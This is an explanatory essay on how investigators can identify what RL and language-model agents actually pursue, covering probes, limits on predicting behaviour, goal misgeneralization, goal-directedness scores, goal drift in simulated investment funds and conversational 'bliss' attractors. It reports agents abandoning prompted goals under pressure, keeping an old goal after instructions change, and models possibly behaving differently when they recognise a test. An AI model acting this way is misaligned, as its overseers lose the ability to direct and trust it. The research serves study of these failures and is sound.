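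*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports a largely negative result. Its agent plays Craftax, a survival game with tasks such as gathering wood and fighting zombies. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the network's activations, could predict which task the agent would complete next. But probes trained on raw observations did just as well, so the probes' accuracy is not evidence that the network represents its current goal separately from its observations. Editing the activations along the probes' directions also did not redirect the agent.

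To change the agent's behaviour through its parameters, the experimenter trained copies of it on a single task, such as killing cows, then moved the parameters that had changed most back into the original. Moving between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million parameters was enough to make the original perform as well as the copy on that task. The write-up interprets these parameters as reflexes tied to particular tasks, not as a general goal that could be redirected to any target. An investigator who relied on probes alone might have concluded that this agent had no targets, although its behaviour could still show some.

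In other networks, researchers can read what an agent is about to do. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. Their probes could decode, for each square, the direction in which the agent would later push a box off it. They then edited these plans to make the agent take a longer route than usual. In the last layer, edits to the agent's own route succeeded in 98.8% of levels and edits to a box's route in 80.6%, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for edits in random directions. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, also found channels that store future moves in a Sokoban network.

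The edits changed the agent's routes but not its final goal of putting boxes on marked squares. Decoded plans could still help investigators find switches of target. In some levels, the agent's plan reassigned a box to a different marked square before the box had moved, a change that an investigator who saw only the end state would miss.

### What behaviour in one environment implies about another

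Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that even a sufficiently competent agent can be predicted from its behaviour in training only within limits. They consider an agent that makes the best decision according to its own model of the world, and they assume that it is grounded, meaning that its model correctly predicts the results of every decision in the training environment. An observer sees those results too, and knows what the agent is trying to maximise. An intervention then changes the conditions by fixing some variable at a value it would not always have had.

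Their main example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, to make as many patients healthy as possible. Patients come in five equally common kinds, and a patient's kind is hidden from both the system and the observer. Blood pressure has two levels, also called 0 and 1.

| Kind of patient | Blood pressure level | Healthy after treatment 0? | Healthy after treatment 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
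| 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | No | No |

Treatment 1 leaves 60% of patients healthy and treatment 0 leaves 40%, so the system chooses treatment 1. Now suppose all patients also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1. To predict the system's choice, the observer can reason as follows.

1. The 40% of patients who were at level 1 anyway are unaffected. Treatment 1 makes all of them healthy, which is 40% of the population, and treatment 0 makes half of them healthy, which is 20%.
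2. The other 60% were never at level 1 in training, so the data don't show how either treatment would work on them there. The system's model may say that all of them would be healthy, or none, or anything in between.
3. The system may therefore expect treatment 1 to succeed in 40% to 100% of patients, and treatment 0 in 20% to 80%.
4. Treatment 1's advantage could be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. Treatment 0's advantage could be as low as 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. Both numbers are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

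Bellot and colleagues describe two models that both fit the table exactly. In the first model, the second drug leads to success rates of 80% for treatment 1 and 20% for treatment 0. In the second model, the rates are 40% and 80%. A system with the first model would keep choosing treatment 1, while a system with the second model would switch to treatment 0, even though the two behaved identically in training.

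Theorem 1 puts this reasoning in general form. Let P_d(z) be the probability that the variable already has the value z when the agent makes decision d, and P_d(z, Y = 1) the probability that it has this value and the outcome is good. If the agent observes nothing before deciding, an observer can rule out decision d* exactly when some other decision d satisfies

P_d(z, Y = 1) > P_d*(z, Y = 1) + 1 − P_d*(z).

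The left side is the worst that d could do under the intervention, and the right side is the best that d* could do. In the medical example, to rule out treatment 0, treatment 1's known advantage among patients already at level 1 would have to exceed 0.6, the share of patients who were not at that level, but it is 0.2. If 90% had been at level 1, and treatment 1 had made all of them healthy and treatment 0 a third of them, the observer could have ruled out treatment 0, because 0.9 is greater than 0.3 + 0.1.

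The bounds become useless as the new condition becomes rarer in training. If the cheese was almost always in the corner, P_d(z) is close to zero for any other position, and each decision could have almost any value between 0 and 1. Goal misgeneralization typically appears under such conditions.

An investigator who uses attractor analysis is in a weaker position than an observer who knows what the agent maximises. Bellot and colleagues consider a medical system that pursues a stand-in for health. If the stand-in is present in at least 90% of cases where the patient is healthy, the bounds widen from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.64 and −0.82. If nothing connects the two, the bounds fall to −1, the lowest possible value. They also fall to −1 if the agent learns that some variable will behave differently but the observer doesn't know how.

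If the agent is also grounded in environments where someone has already fixed some variables, the observer can combine the best bounds from each environment. The combined bounds are at least as tight as those from a single environment.

The theorem concerns an agent that knows about the intervention and works out the best response to it. A frozen maze network may do neither, so the bounds don't apply to it directly. But the result undercuts one argument for trusting such a network, because even perfect skill and correct knowledge of the training environment would not make its behaviour elsewhere predictable.

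### Finding where the target switches

Bellot and colleagues' limits apply to predicting what a policy will do in new conditions without running it in them. The most direct way for an investigator to avoid these limits is to run the policy in the conditions where people will use it and observe what it does. In the medical example, she would present the system with patients who take the second drug. This works well if she knows those conditions and can reproduce them safely, but less well if they will change later, or if the policy has a memory and its target depends on events long before the test.

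The investigator can also accept that the target varies and map how it depends on context. She varies one feature at a time, such as the distance to the cheese, and records the end state for each value. She should score each run against every candidate goal, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did with the proxy and intended goals. If success at one goal falls while success at another rises, the target has probably switched, but if both fall, the policy may have lost its skill.

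With such a map, she can search for the boundary instead of testing everywhere. If the mouse goes to the cheese at a distance of 1 and to the corner at a distance of 33, she tests it at 17 and then keeps halving the interval that contains the switch. She finds the exact distance in five tests, assuming the target switches only once. If the mouse also went to the cheese at distances of 12 to 14, this search could miss that range, so she would need to test at more closely spaced distances.

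When several features matter, the boundary is a surface rather than a single distance. Mini and colleagues' regression estimates this surface as the set of mazes where the predicted probability of reaching the cheese is one half. It gets about one maze in six wrong, possibly because the network acts partly at random near the boundary or because the regression lacks a feature that matters. Mini and colleagues recorded only one run per maze. Running the network many times in each maze would help distinguish the two explanations, since random choices would give mixed results in the same maze, while a missing feature would give consistent results that the regression gets wrong.

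Another option is to train a policy that people can read to see when its target changes. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents a method for training decision trees, which choose each action through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. In a case study, the goal was always in the top right corner during training and a patch of lava never moved. The tree's rules showed that the policy had learned a mistaken goal. Other policies had learned it too, but it would have been harder to notice in a neural network. This approach helps only if a tree small enough to read can do the task, and it doesn't explain an existing network.

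### When a changing target is still one goal

A policy that goes to different places in different contexts may still have a single goal. A person who always buys bread at the nearest shop will visit different shops in different towns. Similarly, the mouse may value both the cheese and the corner, and choose whichever is worth more after accounting for the distance to each.

This idea makes a prediction that an investigator can test. Let the cheese be worth C and lie a steps away, let the corner be worth K and lie b steps away, and let each step of delay multiply a value by γ, a number between 0 and 1. The mouse prefers the cheese when Cγᵃ > Kγᵇ, which is the same as

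a − b < ln(C/K) / ln(1/γ).

Because the right side is constant, if the corner moves one step further away, the mouse should accept cheese one step further away. A mouse with two separate rules would still switch at five squares, wherever the corner was.

The maze network's behaviour gives slight evidence against the simple trade-off. The distance from the decision square to the corner, used alone, predicted the network's choices no better than always guessing "cheese". This is a weak test because a feature can influence the choice and still not improve on that guess, if cheese always remains the more likely outcome. Moving the corner while keeping the cheese at a fixed distance would be a better test.

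When an agent chooses between objects, we can test whether a single set of scores fits all its choices. The scores that Brown and Young fitted to their agents imply that odds multiply across pairs. If an agent chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1 in each case, so the odds for A over C should be 16 to 1, or 94%. An agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would fail the test, because no scores could describe it. Their agents largely passed, so one order of preference is a good summary. But Brown and Young averaged each pairing over many mazes, so the test would not detect an agent that preferred A when both objects were near and B when both were far.

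If the description of a goal may list a separate target for every context, any policy counts as having a single goal. A description that combines several targets should therefore be shorter than such a list and should predict the end state in contexts that the investigator did not use to find the description.

"Get the gem" explains why the Heist agent collects the three keys in mazes with locks, since each key is a step towards the gem. It also predicts that the agent will ignore the keys in mazes without locks, but there the agent still took the blue key first 93% of the time. "Collect the blue, green and red keys in order, then the gem" predicts the first move in both kinds of maze. It is almost as short, and on this evidence it better describes the agent's effective goal.

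## Applying the method to language-model agents

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To turn it into an agent, developers connect it to a program that carries out some of its output as actions, such as moves in a game or orders to buy shares, and adds the results to the text. Training usually starts with predicting existing text and ends with some form of reinforcement learning, so these models too can learn to pursue something other than what their developers rewarded.

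### State, perturbation and return in a text history

Before each action, the model receives the text so far, which contains its instructions, its earlier output and the results of its actions. This text history is the agent's memory. As with recurrent networks, the state of the closed-loop system consists of the environment's state and the agent's memory, but here an investigator can read the memory and rewrite any part of it.

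The analyst can easily reset a language-model agent by saving the history and the environment at any point and restarting from there as often as she likes. She has to sample states, because there are too many to list. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different histories of 1,000 tokens, and agents often work with much longer ones.

The agent also usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities its network assigns, so two runs from the same state can end differently.

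"Return" also needs a looser meaning. The agent's history grows with every step, so the full state never repeats and an exact attractor cannot exist. The investigator has to leave most of the history out of her description, as she leaves out the position of a walking robot, and record only something like the square the agent occupies, the shares it holds or the topic of its latest messages. The agent has returned if this record again matches those from undisturbed runs.

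A state perturbation then means editing the history while keeping the instructions and the environment's rules fixed, for instance by inserting bad decisions that the agent never made. The instructions are varied separately because they normally state the goal. Just as Dash's networks had a different successor map for each goal, a language model has a different one for each prompt. The investigator therefore rewrites the prompt to see whether the end state changes accordingly, and looks for anything else that attracts the agent regardless of the prompt. A model that can recognise a test may behave differently during it than in ordinary use.

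### A language model in a grid world

Arghal, Chen and colleagues come closest to applying these ideas in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model with public parameters, a grid written out as text with one token per cell. The model saw the whole grid, reasoned in writing and chose one move at a time towards a goal square. The grids were 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 cells on a side, with six wall densities ranging from fully open to a maze without loops. For each of the 30 combinations of size and density, they used ten random grids and ran the model ten times on each.

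The model moved optimally less often as the grids grew larger and the walls denser. On average, 97.3% of its moves were optimal in the smallest grids and 78.7% in the largest. The average was 100% in open grids and 66.6% in full mazes.

Each run stopped after 1.5 times the length of the shortest path, partly to filter out cases where the agent moved back and forth. To arrive in time, an agent has to make at least two thirds of its moves optimal if its mistakes only run it into walls, or five sixths if they take it further away. Many of the maze runs therefore probably hit the limit. These runs are among the most interesting for attractor analysis, because an agent that moves back and forth may have settled in a spurious attractor.

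Arghal and colleagues then reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, transposed it, or swapped the start and the goal, all of which kept the task equally hard. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to any of their measures. This is evidence against a policy that succeeds only in certain layouts, but weaker evidence against a preference for one direction. If the goal already lay in a random direction from the start, a tendency to move right would help in some grids and hurt in others, so a test for an overall difference could miss it. Comparing runs with the goal on the right to runs with the goal on the left would be more sensitive.

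A further experiment added a key to test whether a useless object that looks like a goal still attracts the agent. The experiment included about 100 runs of each kind.

| Grid | Runs that reached the goal | Optimal moves | Runs that collected the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key opens a door that blocks the way | 100% | 98.7% | 100% |
| The key is there but the door is not | 98.9% | 97.2% | 17.0% |
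| Two equally short paths, with a useless key on one | 71.4% | 76.0% | 67.3% |
| The same two paths without a key | 75.5% | 74.3% | – |

When the key was useless and there was no door, 75% of the agent's non-optimal moves headed towards the key. That figure needs a baseline, because a random wrong move will often lead towards the key. The simplest baseline would be to run the agent on the same grid without the key and measure how often its non-optimal moves head towards the cell where the key had been.

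The grids with two paths give better evidence. An agent with no preference would take each path half the time, and chance would rarely produce a share as high as 67.3% in 100 runs. Some of the excess could still come from a preference for that side of the grid, which could be checked by measuring how often the agent takes the same path without the key. Arghal and colleagues also conclude that the key lowered the success rate, but with so few runs, a gap of four percentage points could easily be due to chance.

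The agent may make detours to the key because the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, and the prompt does not fully suppress this association. The Heist agent had a similar habit of collecting keys in mazes without locks, but it learned the habit from rewards in that game. With a language model, this explanation is easy to test by calling the object a pebble. If the detours stop, the word "key" attracted the agent, and if they continue, the cause is more likely the object's position or the presence of something unusual.

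### What the model's activations revealed

An agent that misses the goal square may be heading for something else or may have misread the grid. To distinguish these explanations, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to recover the grid from the model's activations just before it began to reason. A small neural network identified the contents of about 70% of cells, while a linear probe identified only 39.1% on the grids where the network did best. The decoded maps often missed walls and marked several cells around the agent and the goal as containing them. But the best guess for the position of each was less than two cells off on average, even in the largest grids.

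After the model had reasoned, the probes' accuracy fell from about 75% to 60%, but a separate decoder became better at predicting the model's next move, with its accuracy rising from 41.5% to 66.5%. Before reasoning, the decoder predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would do so in 0.1%, but this is a weak baseline. Most routes keep going in one or two directions, so a decoder that had learned only the general direction of the goal would easily beat it.

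Arghal and colleagues also checked the model's moves against the decoded maps. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right in the decoded one, which suggests that many errors came from misreading the grid rather than pursuing a different goal. Some of these matches must be coincidence, because two of the four moves are usually optimal in an open grid, so even a map with random errors would make many wrong moves look right. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded one, at about 87% against 82.5%, so the probes missed some of the information the model used.

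Finally, the researchers replaced activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal stood elsewhere. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, either at the grid tokens or at the token just before the move. Replacing them in all layers at the grid tokens is much like showing the model another grid. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had decoded the map, had no effect. The probes therefore show that the information is present there, but not that it guides the agent.

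### Measuring effort relative to ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with the same confound by measuring ability separately. They define goal-directedness as how far a model uses the abilities it has to pursue the goal it was given:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result).

A score of 1 means that the model does as well as its abilities allow, and a score of 0 means that it does no better than chance. A weak model can therefore score 1 on a task it performs badly. A score above 1 would mean that the experimenters had underestimated the model's abilities.

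In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high. The model can measure each block any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%.

1. Ask the model, as a task of its own, to estimate the height of a single block, and record its errors over many trials.
2. Simulate the tower task by adding errors drawn from this record to the true heights and choosing the two blocks that then seem tallest. The average over 10,000 simulations is the result at full ability.
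3. Choose two blocks at random to get the random result, which averages 15 cm.
4. Let the model do the whole task, and put its average into the formula.

Suppose there are five blocks, so a perfect builder would average 17.5 cm. If a model measures well enough to average 17 cm but its towers average 16.5 cm, its score is 1.5/2 = 0.75. Comparing the model with the perfect builder would give 0.6 and count its poor measuring as a lack of effort.

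Most of the eight models, all from early 2025 or earlier, fell short of full goal-directedness, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower without measuring again. Encouragement in the prompt helped a little. Models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which suggests the score reflects something stable about each model.

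The method assumes that a model tries its hardest on the small tasks. If it also holds back there, the method will underestimate its ability and give it too high a score. A low score doesn't show what the model pursues instead. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, which would conflict with measuring a block twenty times.

An investigator could compare candidate goals by applying the formula to a different result for each one. For the agent in the grid, she could measure the share of runs in which it collects the key, and estimate its full ability from runs in which it is prompted to collect the key. If the agent nearly always collects the key when prompted but does so in only 17% of other runs, the key attracts it weakly at most.

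### Goal drift in long runs

When an agent works for a long time, its history accumulates material that may compete with its instructions. Goal drift is a gradual departure from the goal in the prompt. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment fund. They prompted the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in, and no share served both goals. The agent then received news items and emails that encouraged it to pursue the other goal but never ordered it to change.

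One drift score is the fraction of its budget that an agent invests in stocks that suit its goal in an undisturbed run, minus the same fraction under pressure. An agent whose fraction falls from 80% to 60% has drifted by 0.2. When the prompt stated the profit goal plainly, the four models tested drifted by 0.51 to 0.93. A more emphatic prompt greatly reduced the drift.

Drift returned when the prompt told agents to pursue the opposite goal for a while and then switch back. To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with meaningless text of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so length alone was not the main cause. They then restored the original messages sent to the agent but replaced its replies with random strings, and drift grew with the number of replaced replies. They conclude that agents tend to continue the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though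 they call this evidence only suggestive. An agent that copies random strings cannot trade and so gets the maximum drift score, which means the second test shows imitation but no attraction to the rival goal.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These showed essentially no drift over 30 steps of pressure, while the older GPT-4o-mini drifted as before.

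Menon and colleagues then performed what amounts to a state perturbation. They took the history of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had each newer model continue it from step 30 under the same instructions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal in the prompt. An investigator who started every run from a blank history would have found only one of these two end states in the newer models.

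It is less clear that the models that failed to return had adopted a new goal. Menon and colleagues measure drift by what the agent holds, so an agent that inherits the wrong shares scores high on drift until it sells them. In a related test, several models put all their new money into the right shares but kept the old ones, which looks more like an unfinished correction than a different goal. The wording of the prompt also mattered, since GPT-5-mini recovered reliably only when it was told explicitly that the budget included existing holdings. Recording purchases and holdings separately would distinguish an agent that pursues the wrong goal from one that fails to sell the shares it inherited. The runs also lasted only ten steps after the handover, too short to tell a stable end state from a slow return.

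Another experiment changed the instructions and kept the history. After the agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, its prompt was silently rewritten to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. For the first two models, the history predicts the end state better than the prompt does. Inherited histories had different effects in a simulated emergency room, so none of these results should be treated as a fixed property of a model.

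Some long runs end in a state that is clearly not a goal. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. It reports that every model had some runs that fell into a "meltdown" loop, from which it rarely recovered. Such a loop is stable, but it resembles the mouse's dead end more than its corner.

### Conversations that settle on a theme

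The best-known attractor in language models appeared when two copies of one model talked to each other without a task. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published with the model in May 2025, describes 200 such conversations of 30 turns each. Nearly all soon turned to consciousness, then to mutual gratitude, and most ended in talk of cosmic unity, strings of emoji or near silence. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not trained the model to behave this way. The state also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, in which the model had a specific task or role.

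Later models settle into different end states. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports 200 conversations for each of several models. Of the conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.1, 32% ended in the bliss state, but none did from the 4.5 generation onwards. Claude Opus 4.6 most often finished by exchanging single emoji (57%), and Mythos Preview by repetitively discussing why the conversation would not end (55%).

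Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, nevertheless found bliss in four of seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which belongs to a generation where Anthropic found none. They used a different prompt and ran only five conversations per model. They also counted an end state as bliss if another model judged that it showed spiritual convergence or "symbolic compression". An exchange of single emoji might meet that description, but Anthropic classified such exchanges separately. The disagreement may therefore be partly about which end states count as the same attractor.

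A conversation's end state also depends on both speakers. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics, turned each message into a list of 384 numbers that represents its content and style, and compared the final messages. They conclude that each model, when it debates a copy of itself, ends in a region of its own. Part of their evidence is a separation score above 1 for every model:

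S = d² / W,

where W is the average squared distance of a model's final messages from their centre, and d² is the average squared distance between those messages and the nearest other model's. But d² always equals W + W′ + D², where W′ is the other model's spread and D the distance between the two centres. The score therefore cannot fall below 1, and two identical regions would score 2. Four of the eight models scored less than that. The better evidence is that repeated runs of the same model ended in similar places, and that this also happened without assigned sides in the debate.

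When Ko and Geiping had different models debate each other, the models' final messages were on average 23.6% closer together than when each model debated its own copy. Some models were influenced more than others. On a scale from 0 (the model ends where it would with its own copy) to 1 (it ends where its partner would), Claude Haiku 4.5 moved by 0.27 on average and GPT-4.1 nano by 0.67.

None of this establishes that a model steers towards bliss. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* likens the effect to games of Chinese whispers with AI art, which tend to end in caricature. As Ko and Geiping summarise the explanation, each copy replies in a slightly stronger version of its partner's tone, and the increases compound. If every reply were 10% more rapturous than the last, the thirtieth would be about 17 times as rapturous as the opening. A slight bias would therefore be enough to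 produce the effect without either copy aiming at it.

The strongest evidence that the bliss state is not a goal comes from changing the available actions. When Anthropic let copies of Claude Opus 4 end their conversation at any time, the copies stopped after about seven turns, typically before reaching that state. An agent pursuing it would have had a reason to continue. Without the option to leave, the copies had to keep producing messages, much like Dash's agents, which had no "stay" action. Mythos Preview's circular farewells look like another result of this constraint.

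The 13% of safety tests that ended in bliss are harder to explain this way, because the model had another task to do. They show that the basin extends beyond idle conversation, though the automated auditor may also have amplified the tone. Testing the model with a scripted partner that answers politely but always returns to the task would separate the two explanations. If the model keeps steering the conversation back to cosmic unity, the theme is a plausible effective goal, but if the theme fades, the attractor depended on the interaction between the two speakers.
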